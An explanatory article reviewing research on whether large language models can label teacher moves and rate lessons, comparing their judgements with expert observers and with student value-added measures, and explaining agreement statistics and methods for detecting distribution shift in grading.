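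In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (December 2025), Vanacore and Kizilcec found that high scores on a written test of teaching did not carry over to real lessons. They selected six models that had scored 82% to 91% on the Pedagogy Benchmark, drawn from Chilean teacher examinations. They asked the models to label what teachers said in 63 transcripts of mathematics lessons from American schools.

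The transcripts come from the TalkMoves dataset, in which experts had labelled each teacher utterance with one of six moves or none. Vanacore and Kizilcec used passages containing 13,239 utterances, of which 10,522 were labelled teacher turns. They tested each model with four prompts. One only defined the moves, and the others added one example of each move, three examples, or every example in the human coders' manual. The table shows each model's agreement with the experts.

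| Model | Pedagogy Benchmark | κ, no examples | κ, one example | κ, three examples | κ, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| o3 | 88% | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 87% | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

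The dataset's creators reported a κ above 0.90 between human coders. That figure does not come from a fresh coding of these passages, but the gap between the models and the coders is too large for this to explain much of it. The model with the best pedagogy score was not the best at labelling lessons when the prompt included all the examples. Six models with similar pedagogy scores are too few to show whether the two abilities are related, but the results show that a model can score close to 90% on the written test and still be far from matching trained coders.

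Examples helped some models much more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.19 from the full set, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.12 and Claude 4.5 Opus 0.10. GPT-5 and o3 gained little from three examples, and with the full set GPT-5 lost about half of that gain and o3 lost all of it. A district can't assume that a longer prompt will help, so it should test each prompt with the model it plans to use.

The moves also differed in difficulty. These are the results for Claude 4.5 Opus, the best model overall.

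| Move | Example or description | κ, no examples | κ, all examples | Precision, all examples | Recall, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping everyone together | "What did she say?" | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Getting students to relate to another's ideas | "Do you agree or disagree with him?" | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Restating | Repeating a student's exact words | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
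| Revoicing | Repeating a student's idea in changed words | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Pressing for accuracy | "What is 6 times 6?" | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Pressing for reasoning | "Can you explain why?" | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.98 |

Vanacore and Kizilcec suggest that the models do better on moves with an explicit form, such as restating, than on moves that depend on the social situation. Revoicing fits this pattern, because the model has to recognise a student's idea in the teacher's new wording.

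Some of the early failures on the move "keeping everyone together" probably came from an incomplete description of the coders' rules. The prompt without examples defined the move as getting students to listen actively and orienting them to each other. The manual's examples include "Go ahead." and "So x equals five dollars, right?", which few readers would expect from that definition. A human given only the definition might have made the same mistakes. Claude 4.5 Opus's κ for this move rose from 0.13 to 0.47 once it had all the examples.

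Claude 4.5 Opus found 98% of the moments when teachers pressed students for reasoning, but about three-quarters of the utterances it gave this label were wrongly labelled. The published figures imply that this move made up only 1% or 2% of utterances, so even a low rate of false alarms would produce more false labels than true ones. The model could still help a coach who wanted to find every such moment and was willing to discard the errors, but counting its labels would overstate how often a teacher asks for reasoning.

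The highest average precision for any model and prompt was 0.56, with a recall of 0.75. Vanacore and Kizilcec conclude that nearly half of the moves this model identified were false positives. But its precision across the six moves averages 0.50, so the 0.56 probably also includes the easier label of "no move".

These results are for prompted models, and training on labelled lessons may work better. Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Multimodal LLMs 'See' Science Instruction?*, cite earlier work in which smaller models fine-tuned on TalkMoves reached an F1 of about 79%. The best F1 in Vanacore and Kizilcec's study was 61%. The two scores are only roughly comparable because the test samples differed, and the fine-tuned models had the advantage of being trained and tested on lessons from the same collection.

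### Science lessons on video

Transcripts leave out gestures, diagrams and equipment, which are important in science lessons. Shen and colleagues tested whether models could use this information. They collected 82 lessons from YouTube, cut them into 113 clips, and had two researchers label the main teaching practice in each clip. The four practices were presenting a big scientific idea, drawing out students' own ideas, helping students make sense of an activity, and pressing them for evidence-based explanations.

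None of the eight models did well. They labelled 39% to 46% of the clips correctly from transcripts alone, without examples. Always choosing the most common practice would have labelled at least 33% correctly. The best result was 53.6%, from InternVL3-78B, which received still frames from the video along with the transcript. Adding the frames raised its accuracy by 7 points and raised GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 4, but lowered Qwen3-VL's by 1. There were so few clips that a gain of 7 points is only about eight more correct answers.

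Many errors came from confusing the wording of a question with its purpose. In one clip the teacher asked, "What do you think will happen when we drop both objects?" InternVL3 classified this as finding out what students thought. The researchers had labelled it as presenting a big idea, because the question introduced the phenomenon the class would study. The distinction is subtle, and the researchers initially disagreed on some clips.

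The models also had to quote evidence for their labels, and two raters scored this evidence in 60 outputs from two of the models. GPT-4o's evidence scored 2.67 out of 3 on average and InternVL3's 2.40, although InternVL3 had labelled more clips correctly. A district that wants observers to check the model's labels might reasonably prefer GPT-4o for its better evidence.

Several features of the benchmark limit what a school can conclude from it. Many of the videos are demonstrations by publishers and educational organisations, and everyday lessons are probably messier. The researchers also cut the clips around the teaching practices, so the models didn't have to find them in a whole lesson. The two researchers agreed on each label through discussion and report no measure of their agreement beforehand, so the 53.6% can't be compared with a human score. That figure is also generous, because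 some clips had more than one acceptable label and the accuracy score accepted any of them. The best model's published accuracies for the four practices average only about 39% when weighted by the number of clips, and this scoring rule may explain the difference.

### From single moves to ratings of whole lessons

A model's ratings of longer stretches of teaching are harder to test, partly because human observers agree less on such ratings. *Toward Automated Classroom Observation* (2020) describes an early system that estimated CLASS scores for positive and negative climate from classroom video. On 1,044 segments rated by two humans, the two ratings correlated at only 0.42 for positive climate and 0.51 for negative climate. The system's scores correlated somewhat less with human ratings.

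ChatGPT did much worse when researchers first tried it on this task. Wang and Demszky (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate segments of elementary mathematics lessons on three CLASS items and four MQI items. Across three prompts, its correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.11 to 0.35, and most were close to zero. The model tended to give the same score for an item regardless of the transcript. Adding descriptions of the rating levels to the prompt or asking for reasons did not reliably help.

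In the same study, the model generated advice on getting students to reason more. An experienced coach and a mathematics teacher judged 36 of its suggestions and found that 82% described something the teacher in the transcript was already doing. Gaps in the transcripts also led to mistaken feedback. When a student's words were marked as inaudible, the model generated a comment that this might make the student feel ignored.

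Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch (2023), in *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs*, got better results by dividing the task into smaller questions. They asked Llama 2 whether each utterance showed any of 11 behaviours, such as asking an open-ended question. They then totalled its answers over a 15-minute session and used a regression fitted to human ratings to turn the totals into a CLASS score. For pre-kindergarten classes, scores from a version that combined Llama 2's answers with counts of common words and phrases correlated at 0.48 with human ratings, compared with 0.55 between human raters.

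Llama 2 contributed little to this result, since the word and phrase counts alone reached 0.47. In toddler classrooms, counting questions gave a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.39 for the best method and 0.37 for the human raters. A simple count is therefore a useful baseline in any test of this kind. If an LLM's ratings are barely more accurate than a question count, they may reflect little more than how often the teacher asks questions.

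Later studies have tried newer models. Hardy and Kim used Wang and Demszky's test set and found that the ratings of 16 LLMs still aligned poorly with the experts'. Fong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the CLASS manual and 16 transcripts for practice. It received the human scores for half of the transcripts from the start, and for the other half only after it had rated them. It then rated 71 new observations. Across all ten CLASS dimensions combined, its weighted κ with the human scores was 0.68, a level that CLASS researchers usually accept. Within single dimensions, however, its correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.03 for productivity to 0.44 for positive climate.

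Both results can be true because the dimensions have very different average scores. The observers gave an average of 2.4 for concept development and nearly 7 for the absence of a negative climate. Given the published means and spreads, a program that gave every lesson the observers' average score for each dimension, without reading a transcript, would have an overall κ of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on how heavily the formula weights large disagreements. The overall κ is therefore very weak evidence of whether GPT-5 can tell a good lesson from a poor one, so a district should calculate agreement separately for each dimension.

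The separate correlations also need careful interpretation. For negative climate, the observers gave 63 of the 71 observations the best possible score, and with so little variation even an excellent rater would struggle to show a correlation. This does not explain the weak correlation for productivity, where the observers' scores varied more. The reason there may be that the transcripts show little of how children move between activities or how long they wait.

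Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Vega Barajas (2026), in *A Durability and Cross-Language Transfer Benchmark for a Validated Teaching-Feedback Classification Protocol*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, on a related task: classifying 233 Spanish comments by university students about their teachers. Its best F1 for identifying the topic of a comment was 0.89, against 0.85 for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku was slightly better at identifying whether a comment was positive, negative or neutral. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models would rate lessons, because a short comment usually states the student's opinion, while someone rating a transcript has to form their own.

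### Which observers should the model match?

A model's agreement score depends heavily on whether the test compares the model with one observer or with the average of several. In the 2020 study, two observers' ratings of positive climate correlated at 0.42. If each rating combines a view of the lesson that all observers share with that observer's own random error, a model that captured the shared view perfectly would correlate with one observer at only √0.42, or about 0.65.

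Averaging cancels some of the random error. If r is the correlation between two observers, the reliability of the average of k observers is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With four observers and r = 0.42, R is 0.74, and the perfect model's correlation with the average is √0.74, or 0.86. The same model's correlation with a single observer would be much lower.

Comparing a model with the average of several observers, but the observers only with each other, can make the model look better than it is. If two observers correlate at 0.42, a fifth observer would correlate with the average of four others at √(0.42 × 0.74), or 0.56, where 0.74 is the reliability of that average. A model that correlated with the same average at 0.50 would therefore be worse than an ordinary observer, though a vendor could make it seem better by citing the 0.42. Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch reduced this problem by comparing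 each human rater with the average of the others, but most of their sessions had only one or two raters, so that average was often just one person's rating.

Observers' errors are sometimes systematic. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give an example in which human labels are right 90% of the time. A model that was always right would agree with these labels 90% of the time. A model that was right only 80% of the time would agree with them just as often if it repeated all of the humans' mistakes and made as many of its own. This could happen with lessons if observers and models both gave too much credit to a cheerful teacher, and adding more observers with the same bias would not fix it.

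When people may reasonably disagree, or when an obvious error is worse than a borderline one, Resnick and colleagues recommend comparing the model with one rater at a time and averaging the results. Both conditions seem to apply to lessons. The usual method compares the model with the majority's verdict, which treats a 6–4 split as if it were unanimous.

Suppose observers judge whether each of 100 teacher replies helped the student. On the 50 clear replies, 90% of observers give the same verdict, but only 60% do on the 50 borderline ones. Two models each disagree with the majority on ten replies, but model A's ten are all borderline and model B's are all clear.

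| | Agreement with the majority | Average agreement with one observer |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 73% |
| Model B | 90% | 67% |
| A typical observer | – | 67% |
| Majority of three observers | – | 70% |

Models A and B look equal when they are compared with the observers' majority verdict. When they are compared with one observer at a time, model B is about as good as a typical observer, and model A is better than a panel of three. Resnick and colleagues use the term "rater equivalence" for the size of panel that a model can match. A district that can afford only one observer can use this measure to judge whether a model would do better, though agreement with observers does not show that their ratings reflect what students learn.

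Disagreement among observers can also show where a model is likely to be less accurate. In *SIGHT*, Wang, Wirawarn and colleagues (2023) had two people and GPT-3.5 sort online comments about mathematics lectures. The model's agreement with the two people was above 0.7 in the categories where their own κ was above 0.9, but only 0.3 to 0.5 where their κ was between 0.7 and 0.8. Some of that drop would occur even with a perfect model, since it can't agree with both people when they disagree with each other. But the model's agreement fell much further than theirs did, so those categories were probably also harder for the model.

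Observers usually watch the lesson, while the model reads a transcript. If the district wants to know whether the model could replace an observer, it should compare the model with people who saw the lesson. To find out why the model falls short, it could ask a few trained observers to rate some lessons from the transcript alone. If their ratings also differ from those of observers who watched the video, the transcript is probably missing something important.

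## Checking the model's judgements against student learning

Schools ask observers to rate teaching because they want students to learn more, so an observer's rating is a stand-in for learning. A model could match the observers closely and still favour teaching that does little for students. Checking for this requires a measure of what the students in each classroom learned. Most evaluations of AI tools for schools lack such a measure. They rely on figures that are easy to track, such as hours saved and number of logins, according to *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), a report from the US non-profit Bellwether.

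### How far agreement with experts can mislead

Let a be the correlation between a model's ratings and the observers' ratings, and b the correlation between the observers' ratings and student learning. The correlation between the model's ratings and learning must then lie in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If b were 0.8, the ratings of a model with a = 0.95 would have a correlation with learning between 0.57 and 0.95, and matching the observers would be good evidence that the model's ratings track learning. For ratings of short lesson segments, b is much lower. With b = 0.1, the same model's correlation could be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.41. Most models will not be near either limit, but even near-perfect agreement with observers does not show whether students learn more or less in the lessons the model rates higher.

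Hardy and Kim therefore compared models' ratings with both standards. They call the experts' ratings the downstream task and student learning the intended impact.

### The NCTE lessons

The lessons come from the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE) main study, which collected data over three years on about 350 mathematics teachers in four US districts. Its researchers filmed lessons, had experts rate the videos with the MQI and CLASS schemes, and obtained the students' test results.

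Hardy and Kim had each of the 16 models rate transcript segments on seven items. They took the lessons, items and three kinds of prompt from Wang and Demszky's test of ChatGPT. They collected 103,148 ratings and used four of the items in the main comparison with student learning.

| Item | Scheme | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | CLASS | How well the teacher encourages good behaviour and prevents or redirects misbehaviour |
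| Instructional dialogue | CLASS | Whether class discussion builds one idea on another and deepens understanding |
| Imprecision in language or notation | MQI | Misuse of mathematical terms and symbols (reversed, so that a high score is good) |
| Remediation of student errors | MQI | Whether the teacher gets to the root of a misunderstanding |

The other three items cover the teacher's explanations, students' questioning and reasoning, and positive climate. Hardy and Kim left them out of the main comparison because they were weaker measures of the broader qualities that each group of items is meant to capture.

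The study measures student learning using value-added measures (VAMs). A VAM estimates how much more or less a teacher's students gained in a year than their earlier scores and circumstances predicted. In its simplest form, it is the students' average score minus their average predicted score. For example, a class of 25 might have a predicted average of 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of all students' scores. If the class actually averages 0.18, the teacher's value-added is 0.08. But if individual students typically score 0.5 above or below their prediction, chance alone gives the class average a standard error of 0.5/√25, or 0.10, so one year's estimate for one teacher is very uncertain.

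The NCTE data include two such measures, one from the state test and one from a low-stakes test that the researchers set. Hardy and Kim used both and corrected for the noise by dividing each result by the square root of the agreement between the two. For example, if the agreement were 0.36 (an invented figure), a result of −0.09 would become −0.15. The correction enlarges every result by the same factor, so it cannot change the sign of a result or the order of the models.

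### Comparing two orders

Models and experts may use a rating scale differently, so Hardy and Kim compared only how each ranked the lessons. They used Kendall's tau (τ), which is based on whether two sets of scores put each possible pair of lessons in the same order. Here is an invented example with four lessons.

| Lesson | Model's rating | Expert's rating | Teacher's value-added |
|---|---|---|---|
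| A | 6 | 5 | −0.10 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 0.05 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0.10 |
| D | 2 | 2 | −0.05 |

Four lessons make six pairs. The model's order matches the expert's for every pair except A and B, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The model's order matches the value-added order for only two pairs, B with D and C with D, so τ is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. The expert's order matches the value-added order for three pairs, so τ is zero. The model's ranking is therefore close to the expert's, but it still tends to rank lessons higher when the teachers' students gained less.

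When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.67 means 83% of pairs are in the same order, and a τ of −0.33 means 33% are.

Ties are common in real ratings, especially on MQI's three-point scale. The full formula is

τ = (S − O) / √(n₁n₂),

where S and O are the numbers of pairs in the same and the opposite order, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs to which each set of scores gives different values. If the model had rated lessons C and D equally, its τ with value-added would be (1 − 4)/√(5 × 6), or −0.55.

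### Models that agree with one another

Hardy and Kim used distance correlation to measure how strongly the raters' judgements were related. This method calculates how far apart each rater's ratings are for every pair of lessons, then checks whether lessons that are far apart for one rater are also far apart for another. It can detect relations that an ordinary correlation misses, such as when two raters agree about very good and very poor lessons but not about those in between. However, it does not show whether a relation is positive or negative, so a model that exactly reversed another model's ratings would have a distance correlation of 1 with it.

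By this measure too, the models agreed more with one another than with the experts, even when the ratings were of different items. Each model's ratings of different items were also more strongly correlated than the experts' were. For instance, a model that rated a segment highly for mathematical language tended to rate it highly for the handling of errors too. Hardy and Kim infer that the models rely on a general impression of good teaching, whichever item they are rating.

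The agreement between models is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it may seem. Even two excellent models would agree with each other more than with an expert, because they read the same words and the expert's ratings contain random errors. The overlap between the models' ratings of different items is harder to explain away, since experts' ratings of the same qualities overlapped less.

Hardy and Kim attribute the models' similarity mainly to similar pretraining data. That is plausible, but the study did not vary the training data. Developers also fine-tune their models in similar ways, and all the models lacked the same information from the video. Either could produce similar ratings.

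### Agreement with experts and with learning

Models whose ratings agreed more with the experts' did not correlate better with student learning, and in many cases their correlation with it was more negative. For remediation of student errors, the median τ between an individual model's ratings and value-added was about −0.15. Ignoring ties, a typical model rated the lesson of the teacher with the higher value-added above the other in about 42% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

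The judgements of some smaller or older models tracked student learning slightly better but agreed less with the experts. When Hardy and Kim read examples, these models often seemed not to be applying the rubric at all. They may have responded to superficial features that happened to coincide with larger learning gains in this sample. With 192 combinations of sixteen models, three prompts and four items, a few would also look good by chance.

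Hardy and Kim compared models built on the same base, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and found that reasoning at length before answering brought no measurable improvement on either standard. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning also did not help. Extra reasoning may be more useful for arithmetic, where a model can check its own steps, than for judging a transcript, which does not show what the students later remembered.

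Hardy and Kim repeated the comparison after adjusting for district, grade, class size, students' earlier scores, the teacher's knowledge and other factors. They also allowed for how typical each segment was of the teacher's work. The results became clearly negative on every item.

| Item | Models' average τ with value-added, after adjustment | Interval | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
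| Behaviour management | −0.36 | −0.43 to −0.29 | 32% |
| Instructional dialogue | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 | 43% |
| Imprecision (reversed) | −0.18 | −0.23 to −0.13 | 41% |
| Remediation of student errors | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.18 | 38% |

The three items outside the main comparison were negative too, at −0.12 to −0.21.

The result on behaviour management may arise because good management often involves little talk. A teacher whose class has settled routines may hardly mention behaviour, while a struggling teacher may fill the transcript with praise and reminders that read like good practice. The study did not test this explanation, but researchers could do so by deleting those remarks and having the models rate the edited transcripts.

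### Why a vote can make matters worse

Combining several judges' ratings is a common way to reduce error, and it works when the judges make different mistakes. If three models each put a pair of lessons in the right order 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If the models always make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 70% of the time. If each model is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right 35% of the time.

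Averages behave in a similar way. If each of k models correlates with learning at r, and the models correlate with one another at ρ, the correlation between their average rating and learning is

r √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

With r = −0.15, ρ = 0.5 and three models, the correlation is −0.18, and it approaches −0.21 as more models are added. Averaging cancels differences between the models and keeps what they share, so a shared tendency to rate the wrong lessons higher becomes stronger.

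Hardy and Kim tried two ways of combining models. In one, they averaged the models' ratings, weighting each model by its score on the Pedagogy Benchmark. For remediation, the median τ with value-added fell from about −0.15 for single models to about −0.28. In the other, they kept only the segments that every model in a group rated identically, which took τ for behaviour management below −0.2.

The weighted average is a weak test of pedagogical knowledge because leading models have similar benchmark scores. If models with scores of 90%, 85% and 80% rated a lesson 3, 2 and 1, the weighted average would be 2.04, compared with 2.00 without weights. The result shows that averaging these models did not help, but it is weak evidence about whether the most knowledgeable model was the best judge. The fall to −0.28 is also larger than the formula above would give for three models, even with ρ = 0.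 Something besides averaging may therefore have contributed, although the formula is only a rough guide to changes in τ.

The result for unanimous ratings is more informative. For behaviour management, the models' ratings were more at odds with student learning on the segments where all the models in a group agreed. On these segments the group's rating is the same as each model's, so dropping the other segments changes the sample of lessons but not the remaining ratings. A school that has three models rate each lesson, and sends only the disagreements to a human observer, would accept these unanimous ratings without a check.

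### Are the experts' ratings any better?

The experts' own ratings were only weakly related to value-added. In Hardy and Kim's robustness checks, the experts' τ was 0.12 for imprecision, 0.07 for behaviour management, and 0.02 for both instructional dialogue and remediation. If ties are ignored, the experts put between 51% and 56% of pairs in the same order as value-added.

The evidence is weakest for remediation, the item with the largest reported loss from averaging models. It passed five of the seven robustness checks, while the other three items passed all seven. One of the two checks it failed tested whether lessons in the top quarter of the experts' ratings came from teachers with higher value-added than lessons in the bottom quarter. Ranking the teachers by years of experience gave a τ of 0.04, slightly better than the experts' 0.02.

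Hardy and Kim reply that we should expect a weak relation. An expert rates about 15 minutes of one lesson on one quality, while value-added covers a whole year and everything that affects the students' progress. They compare the task to predicting a baseball pitcher's results for a season after watching a few innings of one game.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the true correlation between one teaching skill and student learning is 0.4. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.2 as a measure of the teacher's usual skill, and the VAM has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between the rating and the VAM is 0.4 × √(0.2 × 0.5), or 0.13, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.08. Ratings of an important skill could therefore correlate only weakly with the VAM in data like these.

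Noise of this kind pulls results towards zero, so it cannot explain why the models' results are consistently negative, but chance could still explain this in part. All 16 models rated the same lessons, and their ratings were similar. If this sample happened to include several lively lessons by teachers with low value-added, every model that rates lively lessons higher would show a negative relation. The 16 negative results are therefore much weaker evidence than 16 separate studies would be. The intervals in the adjusted results have the same width for every item in a scheme, which suggests that they describe how much the models differ rather than how much the results would change with other lessons.

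The formula that Hardy and Kim used for their main results gives a rough estimate of how much τ could vary by chance. When the true relation is weak and the n lessons are independent, the standard error of τ is about √(0.437/(n − 4)). For 350 lessons by 350 different teachers, the 95% margin is about ±0.07. A τ of −0.15 would then be hard to attribute to chance, but a τ of 0.02 would be indistinguishable from zero. The published lower limit for the experts' τ on remediation is just above zero, but that calculation seems to treat many ratings of the same teachers as independent.

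The evidence that these models' ratings are negatively correlated with student learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that experts' ratings of the same items are positively correlated with it. For instructional dialogue and remediation, a district could not rely on either the models' or the experts' ratings to identify the teachers whose students learn most.

### Other objections to the result

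The models might have done badly because the transcripts left out things that the experts saw on video. To check this, Hardy and Kim included a baseline of encoders trained to rate lessons from transcripts. Encoders are smaller language models that turn text into numbers for another program to use. Hardy and Kim take the encoders' results as evidence that the task is possible from text alone.

Related work gives this reply only partial support. *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (Hardy, 2025) trained encoders on classroom transcripts and found that their overall scores aligned with value-added measures. Their scores on individual items did not, and it was on individual items that the 16 LLMs did badly. Training also gave the encoders an advantage over a model that has only a prompt, so their success would show that transcripts contain useful evidence, but not that a prompted model could be expected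 to find it.

Models that also receive audio and video would have more information on which to base their ratings. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) describes recent systems of this kind, including one that researchers tested by comparing its ratings with human ones. That comparison cannot show whether the extra information makes the ratings correspond more closely to student learning.

Hardy and Kim's adjusted results control for, among other factors, the teacher's knowledge of mathematics and of common student misconceptions. This knowledge probably helps students because teachers who have it explain ideas and respond to errors better. Adjusting for it may therefore remove part of the effect of the good teaching that the ratings are supposed to detect.

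The adjusted relation is also surprisingly large. For behaviour management it is −0.36, while experts who had watched the video reached only 0.07 before any such adjustment. If the figure were right, reversing the models' ratings would give a district a much better predictor of learning than trained observers provide. One dataset is not enough evidence to justify doing that, because the relation may be particular to these four districts. If reversed ratings also predicted learning in new schools, the negative relation would be real. Otherwise, it was probably an accident of the sample or the adjustment.

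Most of the leading models of 2026 came out too late for the study. Hardy and Kim doubt that newer models will solve the problem, because they trace it to pretraining data that all developers share and found that the choice of model and prompt explained only a small part of the error. They have not tested this prediction, and better agreement between newer models and experts would not refute it, because experts' ratings are only weakly linked to learning. The direct test is to run the newer models on the same lessons. Hardy and Kim claim only that simple prompts are not enough for the models they tried, not that LLMs can never evaluate teaching.

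### The dispute over value-added measures

All these conclusions depend on value-added being a fair measure of what a teacher contributes. Hardy and Kim call it the gold standard for estimating a teacher's effect on achievement, and cite studies that tested such measures by randomly assigning teachers to classes. Critics make three main complaints about value-added, and some matter more than others when it is used to evaluate AI models.

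The best-known complaint is that the estimates are noisy, so a teacher may look excellent one year and ordinary the next. This is a strong argument against dismissing someone based on one year's figure, but a weaker one against using hundreds of teachers' figures to test a model, because the random errors largely cancel out. Hardy and Kim use the estimates only to test models.

Bias is harder to deal with because it does not cancel out. A head teacher may give the most disruptive children to the teacher who is best at managing behaviour. If those children progress more slowly than their earlier scores predict, the teacher's value-added will be too low. A model that correctly rated this teacher's behaviour management as excellent would then appear to be wrong. This could explain some of the negative relation on that item, but probably not all of it, because the same bias should have affected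 the results for the experts, whose ratings of behaviour management were positively related to value-added.

Value-added is also a narrow proxy for what schools want, though a closer one than an observer's rating. In this study it covers progress on two mathematics tests, but a teacher may also make students more confident, more persistent or happier at school. These aims can conflict, for example if intensive practice raises test scores but makes children dislike the subject. CLASS covers general qualities of a classroom, some of which may matter more for these other outcomes. A model's rating of classroom climate could therefore still be useful for some purposes even if it were negatively related to mathematics scores.

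Researchers can also use outcomes that come much sooner after the teaching than a year's test results do. Each case study in *Edustories* (2026) describes a real classroom situation, what the teacher did and whether it worked. Six LLMs predicted the outcome in 310 of these cases, and the researchers compared them with five education experts. However, the experts rated how appropriate each intervention was, while the models predicted whether it would succeed, so their tasks were not quite the same. The models also worked from complete written descriptions, so they had to find much less for themselves than they would in a lesson transcript.

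### Repeating the check in a district

A district that already has value-added measures can repeat the basic comparison. It would run the model on several lessons by each teacher, average each teacher's ratings, and calculate τ between those averages and the value-added for the same year. It should do the same with its own observers' ratings of those lessons. The teacher's years of experience and the previous year's value-added are also worth including as simple baselines, because a model that predicts learning no better than years of experience is of little use for identifying effective teaching.

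The number of teachers limits what the district can learn. These 95% margins come from the same formula as before, with each teacher counted once.

| Teachers | Margin either side of τ |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 350 | 0.07 |
| 1,400 | 0.03 |

With 40 teachers, a true τ of 0.10 would be impossible to distinguish from zero, and the estimate could easily be negative. Small districts would need to pool their results, which is reasonable only if they use similar tests and calculate value-added in the same way.

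Using more lessons per teacher also makes the relation easier to detect. In the earlier example, a single rating with a reliability of 0.2 gave an expected τ of about 0.08. The average of six such ratings from different lessons would have a reliability of 0.6, and the expected τ would rise to about 0.14. A district with 350 teachers could probably detect a relation of that size, but a district with 100 might well miss it.

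Districts without value-added measures can instead test students at the beginning and end of one teaching unit. This gives a result within weeks, and the model can rate the same lessons that covered the tested material. But students may do well at the end of a unit and forget the material by the end of the year, so districts should test at least some classes again later.

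## Detecting a shift when there are no correct answers to compare with

The tests described so far all need correct answers of some kind, such as marks, transcripts, observers' ratings or students' results. A school may start using a grader before it has any of these, or go months between rounds of hand-marking. It still has the students' answers, the grader's marks and often some measure of the grader's confidence. A domain classifier or the distance between embeddings can show whether the students' answers differ from the benchmark's. The grader's confidence, or its agreement with other models, can give a rough estimate of its accuracy.

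### Training a classifier to tell the two sources apart

A domain classifier is a program that a developer trains to guess where an input came from. If it can tell benchmark answers from classroom answers better than chance, the inputs have shifted. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, describe the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of benchmark and classroom answers, and label each one only with its source.
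2. Split each group in half and train the classifier on the first halves.
3. Have it guess the source of every answer in the second halves.
4. Compare its accuracy with the 50% that guessing would give.

If the second halves contain 1,000 answers in total, an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 answers, the classifier would need about 60%. If the groups are unequal in size, a classifier can beat 50% by always choosing the larger one. AUROC avoids that problem, and *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) lists it as an alternative to accuracy.

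The classifier can pick up differences that nobody thought to look for, but many of them are trivial. It may reach 99% accuracy because the benchmark uses curly quotation marks and the school's software uses straight ones, or because the two sets of answers are about different questions. The district should format both sets the same way, compare answers to the same questions where it can, and keep all of a student's answers in the same half.

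Rabanser and colleagues call a shift malignant if it damages the model's performance and benign if it hardly matters. They suggest telling the two apart by having an expert mark the answers that the classifier most confidently assigns to the classroom. If the grader agrees with the expert on 46 of 50 such answers, the shift is probably benign. If it agrees on only 30, the district needs a full test. Because these 50 answers are the least like the benchmark, a score of 30 doesn't mean the grader is 60% accurate for the whole class.

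The classifier can also help to convert a benchmark score into an estimate for the class. The method, importance weighting, gives more weight to benchmark answers that resemble the classroom's. If the classifier was trained on equal groups and gives benchmark answer i a probability dᵢ of coming from the classroom, its weight is wᵢ = dᵢ/(1 − dᵢ), and the estimated accuracy is

(w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

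where cᵢ is 1 if the grader marked the answer correctly and 0 if not. Suppose a grader is right on 90% of long answers and 70% of short ones, and 80% of the benchmark's answers are long. Its benchmark accuracy is 86%. If only 40% of the class's answers are long, the weighted estimate is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.70, or 78%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such estimates usually assume that p(y|x) has not changed. They also cannot allow for a kind of answer that the benchmark lacks, such as one that mixes Spanish and English, because there is nothing to give more weight to.

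### Measuring the distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, sound or image, so that similar items have similar lists. A developer can run the benchmark answers and the classroom answers through the same embedding model and measure how far apart the two groups are. One common measure, which Rabanser and colleagues also tested, is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses the similarity between two embeddings,

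κ(x, x′) = e^(−‖x − x′‖²/σ),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them and σ sets the scale. Then

MMD² = (average κ within the benchmark) + (average κ within the class) − 2 × (average κ between the two).

If the three averages were 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, MMD² would be 0.15. To see whether chance could explain this value, the developer shuffles the source labels and recalculates MMD², say 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the shuffles give 0.15 or more, the groups probably differ.

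This method needs no training, but it can only detect differences that the embedding preserves. "The current flows" and "the current does not flow" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings, although they deserve opposite marks. Like the domain classifier, the method also responds to harmless changes in topic or style.

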